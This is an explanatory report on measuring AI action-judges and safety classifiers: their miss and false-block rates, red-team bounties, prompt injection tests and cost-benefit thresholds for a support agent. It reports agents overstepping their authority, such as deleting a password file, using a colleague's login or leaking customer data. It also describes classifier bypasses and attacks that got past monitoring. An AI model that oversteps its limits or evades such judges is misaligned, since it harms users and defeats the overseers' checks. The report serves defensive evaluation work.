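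Whether a judge would improve on the company's current review of the support agent's emails depends on how careful that review is. If employees click "approve" on dozens of drafts an hour, a judge like auto mode would probably catch more leaks than they do. If one trained person reads every outside email carefully, none of these studies shows that a judge would do better. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The company could measure how many violations its reviewers catch by planting a few in their queue and blocking those emails before they are sent.

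### Codex and other deployed judges

OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex, released in April 2026, covers a narrower set of actions. It reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as using the network or editing files elsewhere, and calls to connected apps that require approval. When it denies a request, OpenAI tells the agent not to try to get the same outcome another way. The system interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it.

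Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic. In their illustration, it denied seven of the 720 actions it reviewed. The agent found a safer route after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached.

These figures don't show whether Codex's judge is better than Claude Code's. Codex's 9.7% falls between auto mode's 5.7% on synthetic leaks and 17% on real overreaches, but each test used different cases, and OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it used. OpenAI also compared the reviewer with users' own approvals, and users approve almost everything, so some of the requests the reviewer denied may have been dangerous. The approval rate therefore doesn't give an exact false-block rate. The results are for the April version, which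 OpenAI has since updated.

Auto-review's coverage gap is larger than auto mode's by design, because the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing valuable, and OpenAI advises customers to improve the sandbox before adjusting the reviewer. For the support agent, the equivalent would be to limit which customer records it can open. Automatic checks can fail in other ways too. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed a review check after two internal coding tasks exposed ways to disrupt its monitoring.

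Companies that use these judges have mostly published impressions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the judge is useful. But a judge that caught nothing and wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls would also deny a call in 10% of sessions if each session contained about 26 judged calls. Someone at Gusto would have to read the denials to learn whether they were useful.

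An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a judge before auto mode was available. It approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person over Slack, but Vorwerck gives no error rate for it. Google's judge and OpenAI's automatic review for customer-built agents also appear to have no public error rates, though both products are closer to the support agent than a coding tool is. A company that adopts one would have to measure its errors itself. In the meantime, it could copy a manager at the health-technology company Garner Health, who uses auto mode in every session but has configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

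## Testing the judge against people who try to mislead it

A miss rate from ordinary traffic is an average over the violations that happen to occur, but an attacker chooses which ones to try. Suppose the support agent's judge misses 10 of the 100 violations in a month, and all ten involve the same kind of file. Someone who wants the customer list can try different requests until the judge misses one, then keep using it. Nearly all of that person's attempts now succeed, while the judge still misses only 10% of everyone else's violations.

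Persistence also helps. If each attempt had an independent chance p of getting past the judge, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeded would be:

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

At p = 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The formula may overstate the danger, because a judge that has blocked one email will probably block a close copy, or understate it, because an attacker learns from each refusal. The practical way to find out is red-teaming, in which people attack the system on purpose and count what gets through.

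### Measures of resistance

The easiest measure is the success rate on a fixed set of recorded attacks, which a company can rerun whenever it changes the judge. The result depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. Without constitutional classifiers, 86% of Anthropic's synthetic attacks on Claude succeeded, but only about 14% did in a sample of prompts from human red-teamers. Anthropic thinks the human prompts did worse because people had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers. With the classifiers on, the success rate in that sample fell to 0.5%. About 86% of the attacks in that sample failed even without the classifiers, so the 0.5% doesn't mean that the classifiers stopped 99.5% of them.

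Recorded attacks also don't change in response to the judge, whereas live red-teamers can adapt. Reports often give red-teamers' results as the number of weaknesses found per thousand attempts. This adjusts for the size of the effort, but it counts a carefully planned attempt the same as a minor variation on earlier ones.

Hours to the first success are a closer measure of the effort an attack takes. However, only people who succeed have such a time, so averaging these times leaves out everyone who gave up. Dividing everyone's total hours by the number of successes includes the time spent by people who gave up.

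After a repair, the company needs to retest with attacks that the people making the repair have never seen (a held-out set). Anthropic trained Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifier to target one reported bypass, so its 99% success against that bypass doesn't show how well it would stop a different one.

### Paid attacks on constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's first large test was a two-month bounty programme for an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. It estimates, partly from participants' own accounts of their time, that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They tried to find one method that would get Claude to answer ten questions about weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. It described the system's design to them and, after a first submission, told them which answers had passed, so they knew more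 than most real attackers would.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine answered more than six questions to that standard. When Anthropic required full detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

The classifiers in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that strict should be hard to get past, so we can't infer much from the result about a system practical enough for a company to use.

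In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its classifiers covering chemical weapons to public testing for a week. Anthropic reports that 339 people took part, spending roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day trial would have missed the successes that followed. Four people got through all eight in the last two days, one of them with a single method that worked on every question.

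Anthropic points out that the trial made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. The lack of a grader wouldn't protect the support company much, because someone trying to steal customer data knows the attack has worked as soon as the data arrives.

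For the 2026 version, Anthropic compared four designs. It counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
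| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The final system's rate of weaknesses found per attempt is about a quarter of the older design's, but it is based on a single weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the older rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably stronger, but these counts are too small to be sure.

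The attempts weren't independent either. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, averaging nearly two attempts a minute, so many attempts were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking criteria, and shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions. The samples should have made weaknesses easier to find, while the new rewards may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

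The one weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find, which Anthropic notes was the longest minimum time for any of the four designs. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of successful attempts rises, so this measure favors a system with one success over a system with 13. Total effort per success, 1,736 hours, is a better measure, although it is also based on one success.

How well the cascade of two text classifiers held up depended on who attacked it. Nobody in the bounty programme found one method that got answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds no such method, the result therefore applies only to attackers with skills and budgets similar to the participants'. Anthropic doesn't report how the same kind of experts fared against the final system.

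### Attacks on Claude Code's judge

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a two-week pilot exercise with auto mode that tested a judge of actions. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, covering data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. It also used existing benchmarks.

Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic repaired the judge, mainly by adding the context described earlier, and Apollo retested it on a held-out set. The judge now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-out attacks combined.

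The repair therefore worked on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, but it also seems to have made the judge miss some attacks it used to catch. Suppose the held-out set had contained 1,000 attacks and the judge had at first missed 120. Catching half of those would leave 60 misses, and missing 2% of the other 880 would add about 18. Nearly a quarter of the remaining misses would then be attacks that the old judge had stopped, and a company that retested only its earlier failures would not find them.

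Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. A determined attacker might also succeed at a different rate, since the held-out attacks weren't adapted to the repaired judge. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval, and it doesn't report whether the repair increased false blocks.

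Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share them with Anthropic. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud.

| Agent | Successful attacks with the judge | Successful attacks without it |
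|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The zero is less conclusive than 720 attempts suggest. By the rule of three, no successes in 720 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.4%. But each scenario ran ten times, so the effective number of cases is smaller, roughly:

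```
720 / (1 + 9r)
```

Here r is the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, r is 1, the test has only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit is 3/72, or about 4%. If the runs are unrelated, r is 0 and the limit is 0.4%. Since no attack succeeded, the results give no way to estimate r, so 4% is the safer figure, though it applies only to attacks similar to these.

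A bigger problem is that Claude's models resisted almost every attack without the judge, as the last column of the table shows. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the judge had almost nothing to catch. The result is good evidence that the whole system resists these attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the judge works.

The Codex figures are more informative about a judge. With Auto-review on, successful attacks fell by about 69%, so nearly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still did. These figures come from July, and OpenAI has since released a newer version. Trajectory Labs also tuned its attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser tools instead of the companies' products. Both choices could affect the comparison between Claude and Codex in ways that are hard to predict.

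The programmer Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, a security researcher demonstrated an attack outside the test set that worked in three of five runs.

### Judges that go wrong without an attacker

Ordinary details can also mislead a judge, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. There were signs of this in earlier tests, where shuffling the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy and auto mode blocked more permitted actions in settings that looked risky.

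Anthropic's red-teaming provides some further evidence. In its 2025 bounty programme, a model graded each answer against a checklist of harmful details. Long answers tended to score higher because they covered more material, and Anthropic believes many were much less useful than their scores suggested. Participants had a financial reason to submit such answers, but an innocent email that happens to be long could mislead a judge just as easily.

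In the public trial, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, but 10% of the submissions for one of the eight questions. Its task was the same each time, so something about that question or its answers must have caused the extra refusals. The overall effect was small; Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of gradings would have come out differently on a rerun. The support company's judge could similarly work well on most emails but often fail to return a verdict when a customer mentions, say, a medical condition.

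This evidence is indirect because it comes from grading answers rather than judging actions. A company can test its own judge by taking cases with known verdicts and changing something the rule doesn't mention, such as the customer's name, the politeness of the request or the order of the attachments. The correct verdict stays the same, so any change in the judge's verdict needs explaining.

The test also needs a control in which the company reruns the judge on identical inputs, because auto mode changed 4% to 5% of its verdicts even when the input stayed the same. If nine of 200 verdicts change on the plain rerun and 12 change when the company swaps customers' names, the names may have had no effect. If 40 change after the swap, the names almost certainly affected the verdicts.

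### A proof about the limits of guardrails

A judge that has withstood many attacks may still fail against a new one. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, though the proof establishes something narrower than the announcement suggests. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev wrote the proof by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules will leave some true statements unprovable.

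Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a program that checks proofs about forbidden prompts. The statement it has to check is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits". The argument then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
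2. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for at least one of them. A search program could then go through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt.
3. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed amount for everything else. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output the prompt, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never confirm it.

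The unprovable fact is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A judge doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. The theorem would also apply to a filter that blocked everything, which no attack could get past. The proof shows that the checker can't prove some facts about forbidden prompts, but concluding that some forbidden prompts will get through requires a further argument. The proof also gives no error rate and, as NIST notes, no method for constructing attacks.

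NIST's practical advice is sound whether or not the theorem supports it. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding a weakness require more resources than attackers have, which also suggests how much effort a test should involve.

### A test for the support agent's judge

The support company should decide in advance who will attack, what they will know and how long they will have. One plan might be:

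| Attacker | What they know | What they can do | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who writes to the support address | Public information and the agent's replies | Send messages and files that the agent will read | 150 hours |
| A salesperson who wants the customer list | The written rule | Ask the agent for things | 50 hours |
| An outside specialist | The rule, the judge's instructions and its reasons for blocking | Both of the above, with automated tools | 200 hours |

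These budgets are only illustrative, but very short tests are unlikely to reveal much. In Anthropic's tests, serious weaknesses often took around 30 hours to find. The company should put in at least as much effort as it thinks a real attacker would. It should include the specialist even if it expects only amateur attackers, because the experts who defeated Anthropic's cascade found weaknesses that the bounty programme had missed.

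The attackers need a copy of the system that can't harm anyone. *CodeIPI*, a prompt-injection test hosted on a UK government site, runs a coding agent in a sealed environment with no outside network and plants fake secrets there. The support company could similarly fill a copy of its database with invented customers and send all outgoing email to a test inbox. If an invented customer's address turns up in the wrong inbox, there has been a leak, and nobody has to debate whether the data was real.

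CodeIPI also mixes 10 harmless cases with its 35 injected ones, which shows whether a defence treats everything as an attack. It found no false positives for any model, but by the rule of three, 10 cases can't rule out a false-positive rate as high as 30%. The support company should include a few hundred harmless requests.

The test should cover the whole system, including the software that carries out the judge's verdicts. In the 2025 bounty programme, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the answer, which made one reported attack appear to defeat the classifiers completely. A similar error might let the support agent send an email before the judge's verdict arrives.

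The company should also run the successful attacks, and a sample of the others, with the judge switched off. Otherwise it can't tell whether the judge or the agent's own model stopped the attacks that failed. The zero in Trajectory Labs' results has this problem.

The company needs to define failure in writing before the test begins. Otherwise, people may disagree afterwards about what counts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports one such disagreement. Someone claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards shortly after its launch in June, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real bypass.

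Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of bypasses in cybersecurity. The rating depends on how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The support company could ask how many customers a leak exposes, how sensitive the data is, whether the method works on other customers and how much skill it requires.

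A reasonable standard would be that the judge fails if either of these happens:

- An attacker finds a method that exposes an invented customer's data in at least two of ten repeats.
- A single leak exposes more than ten invented customers, even if nobody can repeat it.

The threshold for repeats is low because the company can't recall an email. A method that works one time in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The company should also record what the judge blocks after an attack has succeeded. Willison reports that, in a few runs of the August demonstration, auto mode allowed a harmful program to start and then stopped the agent from shutting it down.

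If the judge fails, the company should give some of the successful attacks to the people repairing it and hold back the rest. The retest should include the held-back attacks and the attacks that the old judge caught. It should also include the ordinary test set, to check whether the repair has increased false blocks.

If nobody succeeds in misleading the judge, the company should report how many people tried, what they knew, how long they spent and how many distinct scenarios they covered. It should repeat the test when it changes the judge, the rule or the agent's tools. Apollo likewise expects new testing campaigns when there is a new version of the judge or when the models it oversees become riskier.

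## From error rates to expected harm

A company needs to know how many misses and false blocks to expect over a year of real work. That depends on the miss rate and the false-block rate, and on how many actions its agent takes and how many of them would break the rule.

In the support agent's invented month, 100 of 10,000 calls were violations. That made the table easy to read, but real violations are probably much rarer. Suppose instead that a larger company's agent takes 10 million actions a year and that one in 100,000 would expose customer data, which makes 100 attempted violations. Suppose also that its judge misses 17% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.4% of permitted actions, as Claude Code's judge did in Anthropic's March tests. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with a false-block rate of 0.05%:

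| In one year | 0.4% false blocks | 0.05% false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped | 83 | 83 |
| Violations missed | 17 | 17 |
| Permitted actions blocked | about 40,000 | about 5,000 |
| Blocks that are right | 1 in 480 | 1 in 61 |

On the invented month's traffic, the same judge would be right in about two-thirds of its blocks. It is right so rarely here because of the base rate, b. If m is the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then:

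```
share of blocks that are right = b(1 − m) / [ b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f ]
```

When violations are this rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of blocks that are correct. Even if a judge caught every violation, only one in 400 of its blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct, the judge could wrongly block only 83 of the 10 million actions, a false-block rate of about 0.0008%.

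### How many misses are acceptable

The highest miss rate a company can accept follows from how many violations it can live with:

```
allowable miss rate = violations tolerated per year / violations attempted per year
```

Some violations are reversible. If the agent shares a file with the wrong colleague, someone can revoke the access. Suppose the agent attempts 100 such violations a year. A company that could tolerate 20 of them getting through can accept a judge with a miss rate of 20%. If each violation would instead send a customer's medical details to a stranger, the company might tolerate one in ten years, or 0.1 a year, which allows a miss rate of 0.1%. A judge that misses 17% of violations meets the first standard, but its miss rate is 170 times what the second allows.

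It meets the first standard only narrowly. Seventeen misses is an average, and the total would exceed 20 by chance in about one year in six. The 17% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs up to about 30%. The second standard needs more careful wording, because an average of one exposure per decade still means a 63% chance of at least one in any given decade. To reduce that chance to 10%, the company would need a miss rate of about 0.01%.

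Most companies will have both reversible and irreversible violations, so they need to count the attempts at each kind separately. If only ten of the 100 attempts would be irreversible, the allowable miss rate for those ten rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Where the damage occurs probably affects this mixture. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. By their figures, the damage was hard to reverse in one of about 1,040 episodes that affected only the code or the current task, compared with five of 49 that affected systems outside the project. The counts are small, and the model that rated severity matched expert ratings only 64% of the time. Still, they suggest that the support agent's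 violations may be harder to reverse, because most of them involve sending things out.

### When a block is worth its cost

Tolerated violations take no account of harmless work that the judge stops. To include it, let p be the probability that a particular action is a violation, V the cost of letting a violation through, and F the cost of blocking a permitted action. Allowing the action has an expected cost of pV, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when:

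```
pV > (1 − p)F
p  > F / (F + V)
```

If a false block wastes $5 of an employee's time and an exposure costs $500,000, the threshold for blocking is 5 in 500,005, or about 1 in 100,000, which is also the base rate. Allowing everything would cost $50 million a year in exposures, the same amount that blocking everything would cost in lost work. Any evidence that an action is more suspicious than average is therefore enough to justify blocking it.

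The judge's 40,000 false blocks therefore look much less serious than they did in the table, because they cost $200,000 a year while the 17 misses cost $8.5 million. Each blocked action has a 1-in-480 chance of being a violation, so a $5 block prevents more than $1,000 of expected harm. An allowed action has about a 1-in-590,000 chance of being a violation, which is below the threshold. The company should follow the judge both when it blocks an action and when it allows one, even though nearly every block is a mistake.

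At these costs, the company might want a stricter judge. The first stage of Claude Code's judge, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls and missed 6.6% of overreaching actions. On the support agent's traffic, those errors would cost about $7.6 million a year, compared with $8.7 million for both stages. But the first stage alone would also wrongly block 850,000 calls a year, or more than 2,300 a day, and the cost of each false block probably wouldn't stay at $5, because employees might give up on the agent or start emailing customer data themselves. The saving would also disappear if an exposure cost less than about $390,000.

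The conclusion changes if a typical violation costs only $2,000, perhaps because a colleague saw an address she didn't need. The judge's false blocks then cost more than the violations it stops. The break-even point is about $2,400 per violation, or $300 for the judge with a false-block rate of 0.05%.

Many judges return a score between 0 and 1, and it is tempting to block whenever the score passes 0.5. Beno fixed that cut-off before running any models. If the score were the true probability of a violation in real traffic, 0.5 would be the right cut-off only when a false block costs as much as a violation. But a score's meaning depends on the mix of cases behind it. If a judge's scores are accurate on a test in which half the cases are violations, they convert to real traffic like this:

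```
real odds = [ score / (1 − score) ] × [ b / (1 − b) ]
```

A score of 0.5 then means that the evidence favors neither answer, so the action's chance of being a violation is the base rate, 1 in 100,000. This happens to make 0.5 the right cut-off for the support agent's costs. A score of 0.9 corresponds to only about 9 in 100,000. The conversion needs accurate scores, though, and Beno doesn't establish that any of the tested models produces them.

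Another approach is to set an error standard in advance without calculating costs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) does this for models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. To qualify for enforcement, a combination of model and threshold had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted had to be necessary. None of the 12 combinations met both conditions. Setting the standard beforehand stops a company from lowering it after seeing the results, but round percentages can be badly wrong for rare events. Requiring 90% of the support judge's blocks to be right would allow about nine false blocks a year, when the costs above justify 40,000.

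### Many actions and many rules

Even a low false-block rate per action can make an interruption likely over a whole task, because each action is another chance for an error, just as each attempt gives a persistent attacker another chance to succeed. If errors are independent, a judge that wrongly blocks 0.4% of permitted actions has a 55% chance of interrupting a task of 200 permitted actions at least once (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). At a rate of 0.05%, the chance is under 10%. For a support ticket that takes ten actions, the chance is 4% even at the higher rate, so the same judge could be a nuisance in a long data-cleaning job and barely noticeable in ordinary support work.

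Errors are rarely independent. If the judge is prone to wrongly blocking actions on one kind of file, most of its false blocks will occur in tasks that use that kind of file. The same number of false blocks then interrupts fewer tasks, but interrupts each of them more often.

The number of rules matters in a similar way. For the 23 rules in Beno's tests, the table compares the share of harmless actions that independent errors would interrupt with the share that the models actually interrupted:

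| Model and rule text | False positives per rule | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14, definitions only | 2.49% | 44% | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14, with examples | 0.83% | 17% | 4.8% |
| Liquid d1-ultra, with examples | 0.23% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

The gap exists partly because errors cluster. An action that looks like a deletion may set off the rules on deleting files, overwriting files and discarding changes, but those three false positives cause only one interruption.

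The two measures also cover different actions. The rate per rule includes false positives on hazardous actions, such as a real leak that also triggers the deletion rule, and these errors don't interrupt harmless actions. Only about a quarter of the labels used to calculate that rate came from the 252 harmless actions. If Jev's false positives with examples had been spread evenly, about 48 would have fallen on those 252 actions, but Jev interrupted only 12 of them. Either several errors fell on each of the 12, or most of Jev's errors fell on hazardous actions.

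Liquid d1-ultra, by contrast, interrupted slightly more harmless actions than independence predicts. It also interrupted more of them than Jev did, although its false-positive rate per rule was less than a third of Jev's. A company that chose between them by per-rule rate would pick the one that interrupts more harmless work, which is why Beno recommends measuring interruptions per action.

Overlapping rules also help, because a hazardous action missed under one rule may be caught under another. With definitions alone, Jev missed 10.7% of individual rule violations, but only 3.1% of hazardous actions were missed under every rule they broke.

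### Second judges and second attempts

Adding a second judge seems like an easy way to reach a very low miss rate. If the first misses 17% of violations and the second misses 10%, multiplying the two gives 1.7%, or fewer than two misses a year instead of 17. The multiplication is valid only if the two judges' misses are independent. In general, where r is the correlation between them:

```
both miss = m₁m₂ + r · √[ m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) ]
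```

If the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the combined miss rate is 5.1%, three times the estimate that assumes independence. If the first judge misses every violation that the second misses, the combined rate is 10%.

Correlated errors matter most when the target miss rate is very low. Two judges that each miss 3.2% of violations would together meet the 0.1% standard for irreversible exposures if their errors were independent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises their combined miss rate to 0.4%, four times too high. There is some evidence from Anthropic's weapons classifiers that errors overlap less when judges read different kinds of input, but a company has to measure the overlap on its own violations. If either judge can block an action, their false blocks roughly add up, so two judges that each wrongly block 0.4% of actions will together wrongly block up to 0.8%.

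The estimate of 17 misses a year is based on one attempt per violation, and retries would raise it. If the agent retried half of the blocked violations once, with the same 17% chance of getting through, the yearly total would rise to 24. If it made up to three attempts at each violation, the total would reach 43. To keep the total at 17 with up to three attempts, the judge could miss only 6% of single attempts.

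Those figures again assume independence. Whether or not that holds, the company should count repeated attempts at the same violation as one attempted violation. If the judge blocks a spreadsheet twice but lets it through on the third attempt, it has failed to stop the violation, even though two of its three decisions were right.

### Estimating the base rate

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and a real company has to estimate its own. Incident logs are the obvious place to start, although they contain only the violations that got past the judge and that somebody then noticed. The company can correct for both:

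```
attempted violations = incidents noticed / (miss rate × share of leaks noticed)
```

Suppose customers report two leaks in a year, the judge misses 17% of violations, and about a quarter of leaks are discovered. This gives an estimate of 47 attempted leaks. But with only two reported leaks, chance alone makes anything from about 6 to 170 attempts plausible, before allowing for errors in the other two numbers.

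The share of leaks noticed is the hardest to know, but comparing two independent lists of leaks can give an estimate. If employees report ten leaks and an automatic monitor separately found eight of them, the monitor probably catches around 80%. IT Brief UK reports a similar check at OpenAI, whose monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others. Over five months and tens of millions of internal coding sessions, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by red-teaming. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 sessions, but the figure depends on what OpenAI counts as moderate.

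The judge's blocks contain more of the evidence, but someone has to read them to find it. If the company counted every block as a violation, it would get a base rate of 0.4%, which is 400 times too high. If it read a random 4,800 of the 40,000 blocks, it would find about ten real violations. It could then estimate that the judge stopped 83 violations and that the agent attempted 100.

Automatic counts are more reliable for common problems. *Wink* (2026) reports that language-model classifiers found misbehaviour in about 29% of 42,920 recorded sessions with coding agents. An extra 0.4% of false alarms would hardly change that figure. But the 29% includes failed tool calls and ignored instructions, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents cause serious harm.

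Random audits avoid the judge's blind spots, but reviewers have to read a very large number of actions. If they check 3,000 random actions and find no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the violation rate of 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the assumed rate. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 actions and find no violations.

A company can screen transcripts first so that fewer need review. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude had access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. It scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is a useful but weak check on the method, because a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still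 find all four 5% of the time.

Researchers can also estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) proposes importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered model that fails more often and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered agent leaks data in 1 run in 100, and each of those leaks is 1,000 times less likely under the original agent, the original leaks in about 1 run in 100,000. The estimate becomes unreliable if the altered agent seldom produces some kind of leak that the original produces. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not have.

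### What studies of overstepping agents can add

Several published studies report that agents often overstep their bounds. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something out of bounds, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and model. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5% on harmless tasks. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

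None of these is a base rate for ordinary work, because the researchers built a temptation into every task. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, started from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. The figures estimate how often an agent gives in when it meets a temptation, and a company also needs to know how often that happens:

```
base rate per action = share of tasks with a temptation × share in which the agent oversteps / actions per task
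```

If the support agent handles a million tickets a year with ten actions each, one ticket in 1,000 gives it an incentive to expose data, and it does so in 10% of those cases, the result is the 100 violations assumed above. With the lowest and highest rates that Qu and colleagues found, there would be 2 or 277. Splitting the estimate into these two rates helps because tickets with such an incentive are ten times as common as violations, so an audit can count them with much less reading. The company can then test its agent on copies of those tickets.

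How often agents overstep depends heavily on the situation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had a model continue each one towards a chosen temptation. A second model could barely tell the continuations from genuine sessions, so the agents probably behaved much as they would in real use. Agents overstepped at rates from 1% to 94%, depending on the scenario and model. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available, it used the colleague's in 1% to 6% of sessions.

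The base rate also depends on the software that runs the model. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission checks turned off. A company that changes its agent's software could therefore change its base rate more than tenfold while keeping the same model, so it should estimate the rate again.

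Real sessions are a better guide to how often serious trouble occurs. Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, or about one in 1,900 sessions. According to an earlier study they cite, one of their two data sources averages roughly 59 tool calls per session. If sessions from the other source were as long, the rate would be about one per 110,000 calls, which is surprisingly close to the invented base rate. The comparison is rough because many of the sessions were probably shorter, which would make the true rate higher, as would any damage that developers didn't notice or mention. The definition matters even more, since counting every episode in which the agent went beyond its stated task, harmful or not, would multiply the rate by about 150.

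With evidence like this, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The table shows the effect on the judge that misses 17% and wrongly blocks 0.4%:

| | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations attempted per year | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Violations missed | 170 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Blocks that are right | 1 in 49 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 4,800 |
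| Allowable miss rate, 20 slips a year | 2% | 20% | No limit |
| Allowable miss rate, one exposure in ten years | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Cost per violation at which the judge breaks even | $240 | $2,400 | $24,000 |

The judge makes about 40,000 false blocks at all three base rates, so a company can't detect an error in its base-rate estimate by watching how often the judge blocks. For reversible slips, the company needs a good estimate because the judge is far too weak at the highest rate, while at the lowest the company could meet its standard without any judge. For irreversible exposures, the judge fails at all three rates, so the company can tell without a better estimate that this judge isn't good enough by itself.

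## Deciding whether the judge may block on its own

A judge that misses 17% of violations is too weak to be the only protection against irreversible exposures, but the support company could still let it block actions. The company can give the judge the power to stop an action while requiring a further check on any action the judge would allow.

Wrongly stopping an action costs time, so the false-block rate decides whether the judge should have that power. Wrongly letting one through exposes a customer, so the miss rate decides whether the judge's approval should be final. Suppose the agent attempts 100 violations a year by email, and people currently approve every email. This table shows how many violations would get through:

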